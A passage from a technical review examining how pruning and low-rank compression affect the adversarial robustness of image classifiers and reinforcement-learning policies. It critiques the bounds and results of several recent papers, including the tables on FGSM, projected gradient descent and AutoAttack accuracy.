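The results are clearest for Swin, where accuracy under attack falls by 30 points while clean accuracy falls by only 1.4, so tests on clean images alone would barely reveal the change. Light penalties reduce accuracy only slightly in either network.

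Universal perturbations, which mislead a network on many images, help distinguish the effect of concentrating the weights from the effect of enlarging them. When Barsbey and colleagues made all the weights larger without concentrating them, the network became more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. Concentrating the weights at a fixed size made it more vulnerable to both. This supports their explanation, since a perturbation along a direction to which the whole network is sensitive should work on most images.

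Adversarial training did not remove the effect. When attacked images made up half of every training batch, all the networks became more robust, but the more compressible ones were still less robust than the others by about the same proportion. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a sparsity penalty also remained more vulnerable after it was given a new final layer for CIFAR-10, with its other weights fixed.

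A developer who needs a small network may have to accept some of this loss. Barsbey and colleagues compared an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet18 with one trained to be compressible. The ordinary network was more accurate before pruning, with and without an attack. As they removed more filters (the convolutional equivalent of neurons), its accuracy fell much faster, and the compressible network became the more accurate of the two. They reduced the loss by discouraging large differences among the dominant filters and by letting the number of removed filters vary between layers. Two existing robust pruning methods also keep $\|W\|_\infty$ lower than ordinary pruning does, although neither was designed to.

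### Low-rank training with even singular values

If the danger comes from a few dominant singular values, a low-rank layer whose singular values are nearly equal may be safer. GCORN's orthonormal weights apply the same idea without reducing the rank. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) writes each weight matrix as $USV^\top$, where $S$ is a small $r\times r$ matrix and the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal, so the layer's singular values are those of $S$. Each round of training adds new directions to $U$ and $V$ based on the gradient, updates $S$, and drops the smallest singular values, so the rank adjusts during training.

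While $S$ is being updated, a penalty pushes its singular values together:

$$\mathcal{R}(S)=\left\|S^\top S-\frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}\,I\right\|_F.$$

The penalty is zero if all the singular values are equal. For singular values of 2 and 1, their squares are 4 and 1, each 1.5 away from the average of 2.5, and the penalty is 2.1. It also limits the condition number $\kappa$, the largest singular value divided by the smallest:

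$$\kappa(S)\le\exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{R}(S)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value. In the example, the limit is 4.5 and the true value is 2.

The table gives percentage accuracy under the strongest tested version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. UCM is a collection of aerial photographs. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

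| Network and data | Parameters removed | Full network | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 96% | 54.96 | 43.39 | 53.30 |
| VGG11, UCM | 95% | 39.45 | 28.92 | 32.85 |
| ViT, UCM | 88% | 89.71 | 62.45 | 69.94 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 34.97 | 28.74 | 32.77 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 31.76 | 21.59 | 30.77 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 32.09 | 30.32 | 38.05 |

Ordinary low-rank training reduces robustness in every row, as the theory of Barsbey and colleagues predicts, and the penalty always restores some of it. Clean accuracy stays within a percentage point of the full network's. Even with the penalty, the compressed network is more robust than the full one only in the last row, and for ViT on the aerial photographs it remains 20 points behind. Schotthöfer and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that worked best for each network, which slightly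 favours their method.

A greater concern is that the figures may overstate the low-rank network's robustness, because none of the main tests used a multi-step attack designed for it. FGSM is weak because it takes only one step. Another attack, Mixup, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.1% for the full VGG16 but only to 81.3% for the penalised one. A thirtyfold increase in Mixup's strength lowered the penalised network's accuracy by just 6 points. Such a small drop often means that the attack has failed to find the harmful directions.

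A low condition number also does not imply that the largest singular value is small. The matrix with four singular values of 5 has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible, but it magnifies some changes five times as much as the full-rank matrix does. This does no harm if the useful part of the image lies in the same four directions, because the layer then magnifies the image and the attack equally. If much of the image lies in other directions, the layer discards that part while still magnifying the attack.

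Schotthöfer and colleagues rely on a bound that covers only the first case. Under this bound, the relative change in a layer's output is at most $\kappa$ times the relative change in its input. Suppose a layer keeps the first of two input values and discards the second. Its only non-zero singular value is 1, so $\kappa=1$. For the input $(0.1, 1)$, adding 0.01 to the first value changes the input by 1% but the output by 10%. Non-zero singular values of similar size therefore don't guarantee robustness when the rank is low.

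### Pruning individual weights during adversarial training

Low-rank training removes whole patterns, while unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that unstructured pruning has two opposing effects. Moderate pruning makes the weights smaller overall and lowers the Lipschitz constant. Extreme pruning can leave entire rows or columns empty, which makes the smallest singular value zero and the condition number infinite.

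They count zero singular values when they compute the condition number, whereas Schotthöfer and colleagues leave them out. The matrix with four singular values of 5 and the rest zero has a condition number of infinity by the first definition and 1 by the second. An infinite condition number is not itself a weakness, because it can result from a row of zeros, which only switches off a neuron.

The theorem that is meant to connect the two quantities is

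$$\frac12\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|}\le\kappa(W),$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores near the input. Feng and colleagues infer that $\kappa$ must rise as pruning makes $\|W\|$ smaller. But $L$ shrinks as well. In a network with one layer, the left side can never exceed 1, and no condition number is below 1, so the inequality is always true and places no limit on anything.

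Their method, TSCNC, estimates how much the error on attacked images would change without each weight, and removes the weights that matter least. It then trains the rest on attacked images with the additional penalty

$$\lambda\sum_l\log\left(\tau+\|W_l\|_F^2\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\tau$ is a small constant. The paper describes this as a constraint on the condition number, but it depends only on the total size of each weight matrix. The matrices with 100 singular values of 1 and four of 5 would receive exactly the same penalty.

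Still, it helps a great deal in practice. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a WideResNet on attacked CIFAR-10 images. HYDRA and MAD are earlier methods that also combine pruning with adversarial training, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

| Weights removed and attack | HYDRA | MAD | TSCNC without penalty | TSCNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, projected gradient descent | 53.27 | 54.20 | 55.25 | 57.63 |
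| 90%, AutoAttack | 49.16 | 49.50 | 49.92 | 54.09 |
| 95%, projected gradient descent | 52.21 | 53.85 | 51.37 | 56.32 |
| 95%, AutoAttack | 47.46 | 47.55 | 45.61 | 53.54 |

Under AutoAttack, raising sparsity from 90% to 95% lowers accuracy by 4.3 points without the penalty and by only 0.6 with it. At 95%, TSCNC without the penalty does worse than both older methods. These attacks are much stronger than FGSM, so the comparison between pruning methods is fairly convincing. It is less clear why the penalty helps, since it doesn't directly control the spread of singular values.

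The table has no unpruned network, so it cannot show whether pruning helps or hurts. Feng and colleagues did test an unpruned network, and report that accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 68.68% without pruning to 72.76% at 90% sparsity. But 72.76% is 15 points higher than the accuracy in their main comparison for the same type of network, dataset, sparsity and attack. A difference in the adversarial training might explain part of the gap, but the claim that moderate pruning increases robustness needs better evidence.

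### Pruned reinforcement-learning policies

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses an agent's actions, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. An attacker can alter what the agent observes at each step without changing the actual state of its surroundings. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that the loss of expected reward under the worst such attack is at most

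$$\alpha\,c\,\tilde{L}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \tilde{L}=\prod_l\min\left\{\|W_l\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_l\|_1\|W_l\|_\infty}\right\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to an observation, $c$ depends on how random the policy is, and $\|W_l\|_1$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column, not the sum over the whole matrix as before. The formula applies to activations such as ReLU, which do not amplify changes in their input. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these norms, so pruning can lower the bound but cannot raise it.

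The title claims more than this. A lower bound on the damage doesn't mean that the network itself has become less sensitive. For example, consider what happens when pruning removes the $-1$ from

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to give}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer's contribution to $\tilde{L}$ falls from 2 to 1.73, but its largest singular value rises from 1.41 to 1.62. The rows of the first matrix are perpendicular. Removing the negative weight makes them point in more similar directions, so one change in the input can now affect both outputs strongly.

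The guarantee is also very loose. The factor $\alpha$ is $2\left(1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right)R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. For the common choice $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but no attack could reduce the agent's total discounted reward by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $c\tilde{L}\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.075$, one of the values used in the experiments, and actions that vary with a standard deviation of 1, $\tilde{L}$ would have to be below 0.34, which is so small that the policy would barely respond to what it observes.

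Pedley and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) and gradually pruned individual weights during training. They compared four ways of choosing the weights and tested each policy against four attacks, one of them random. The best balance between performance with and without attacks came at 30–50% sparsity for Hopper and Walker2d and at 50–70% for HalfCheetah. At these levels, the pruned policies performed 1.1 to 1.6 times as well under attack as an unpruned policy also trained for robustness. Removing the smallest weights gave the most consistent results.

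These ratios are somewhat optimistic because Pedley and colleagues chose the sparsity level for each method after seeing its results. With only five training runs per setting, the best of several levels tends to look better than it is. The gains were also smaller and less consistent against an attack that pushes the agent towards observations it predicts will lead to low reward. On Walker2d, robustness collapsed once pruning removed more than half the weights.

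### Why pruning studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies remove. Barsbey and colleagues concentrate the weights in a few neurons or singular values, while Feng and colleagues and Pedley and colleagues remove individual weights. The example of the 400 remaining weights shows how the two approaches can have opposite effects at the same level of sparsity. Consistent with this, Barsbey and colleagues found that adding an $\ell_1$ penalty on individual weights offset the harm from neuron sparsity but not the harm from low rank.

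The amount of compression matters because penalties that make a network sparse usually also shrink its weights, which can improve robustness, but concentrating the remaining weights can reduce it. When Barsbey and colleagues applied a standard sparsity penalty to a ResNet18, robustness rose slightly, then fell as the remaining weights became more concentrated. A study that stops at moderate sparsity can therefore find a benefit even if extreme sparsity would be harmful. The turning point varies between networks, as it did for the three robots, so a percentage that is safe for one may not be safe for another.

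The suitable attack strength for measuring the effect of compression depends on how the network was trained. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ViT only on clean CIFAR-10 images. It classified 11.1% of images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255, and none at the usual limit of 8/255. Compression cannot lower an accuracy of zero, so a researcher testing at 8/255 could wrongly conclude that it has no effect. When attacked images made up half the training data, accuracy at 8/255 was 17.9%, high enough for a difference to appear. Barsbey and colleagues therefore used a quarter of the usual limit for networks without full adversarial training. They also cite recent benchmarks in which pruning methods designed for robustness did only marginally better than removing the smallest weights.

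Finally, a weak or transferred attack can reverse the robustness ranking of a full network and its low-rank version. When Schotthöfer and colleagues computed a moderate FGSM attack directly on each version of their VGG16 for aerial photographs, accuracy was 76.4% for the full network and 72.4% for the low-rank one without the penalty. When they computed the attack on the full network and applied the altered images to both, the low-rank network scored 91.8%. It looks far more robust than the full network in the second test because an attack computed on different weights misses many of its sensitive directions.
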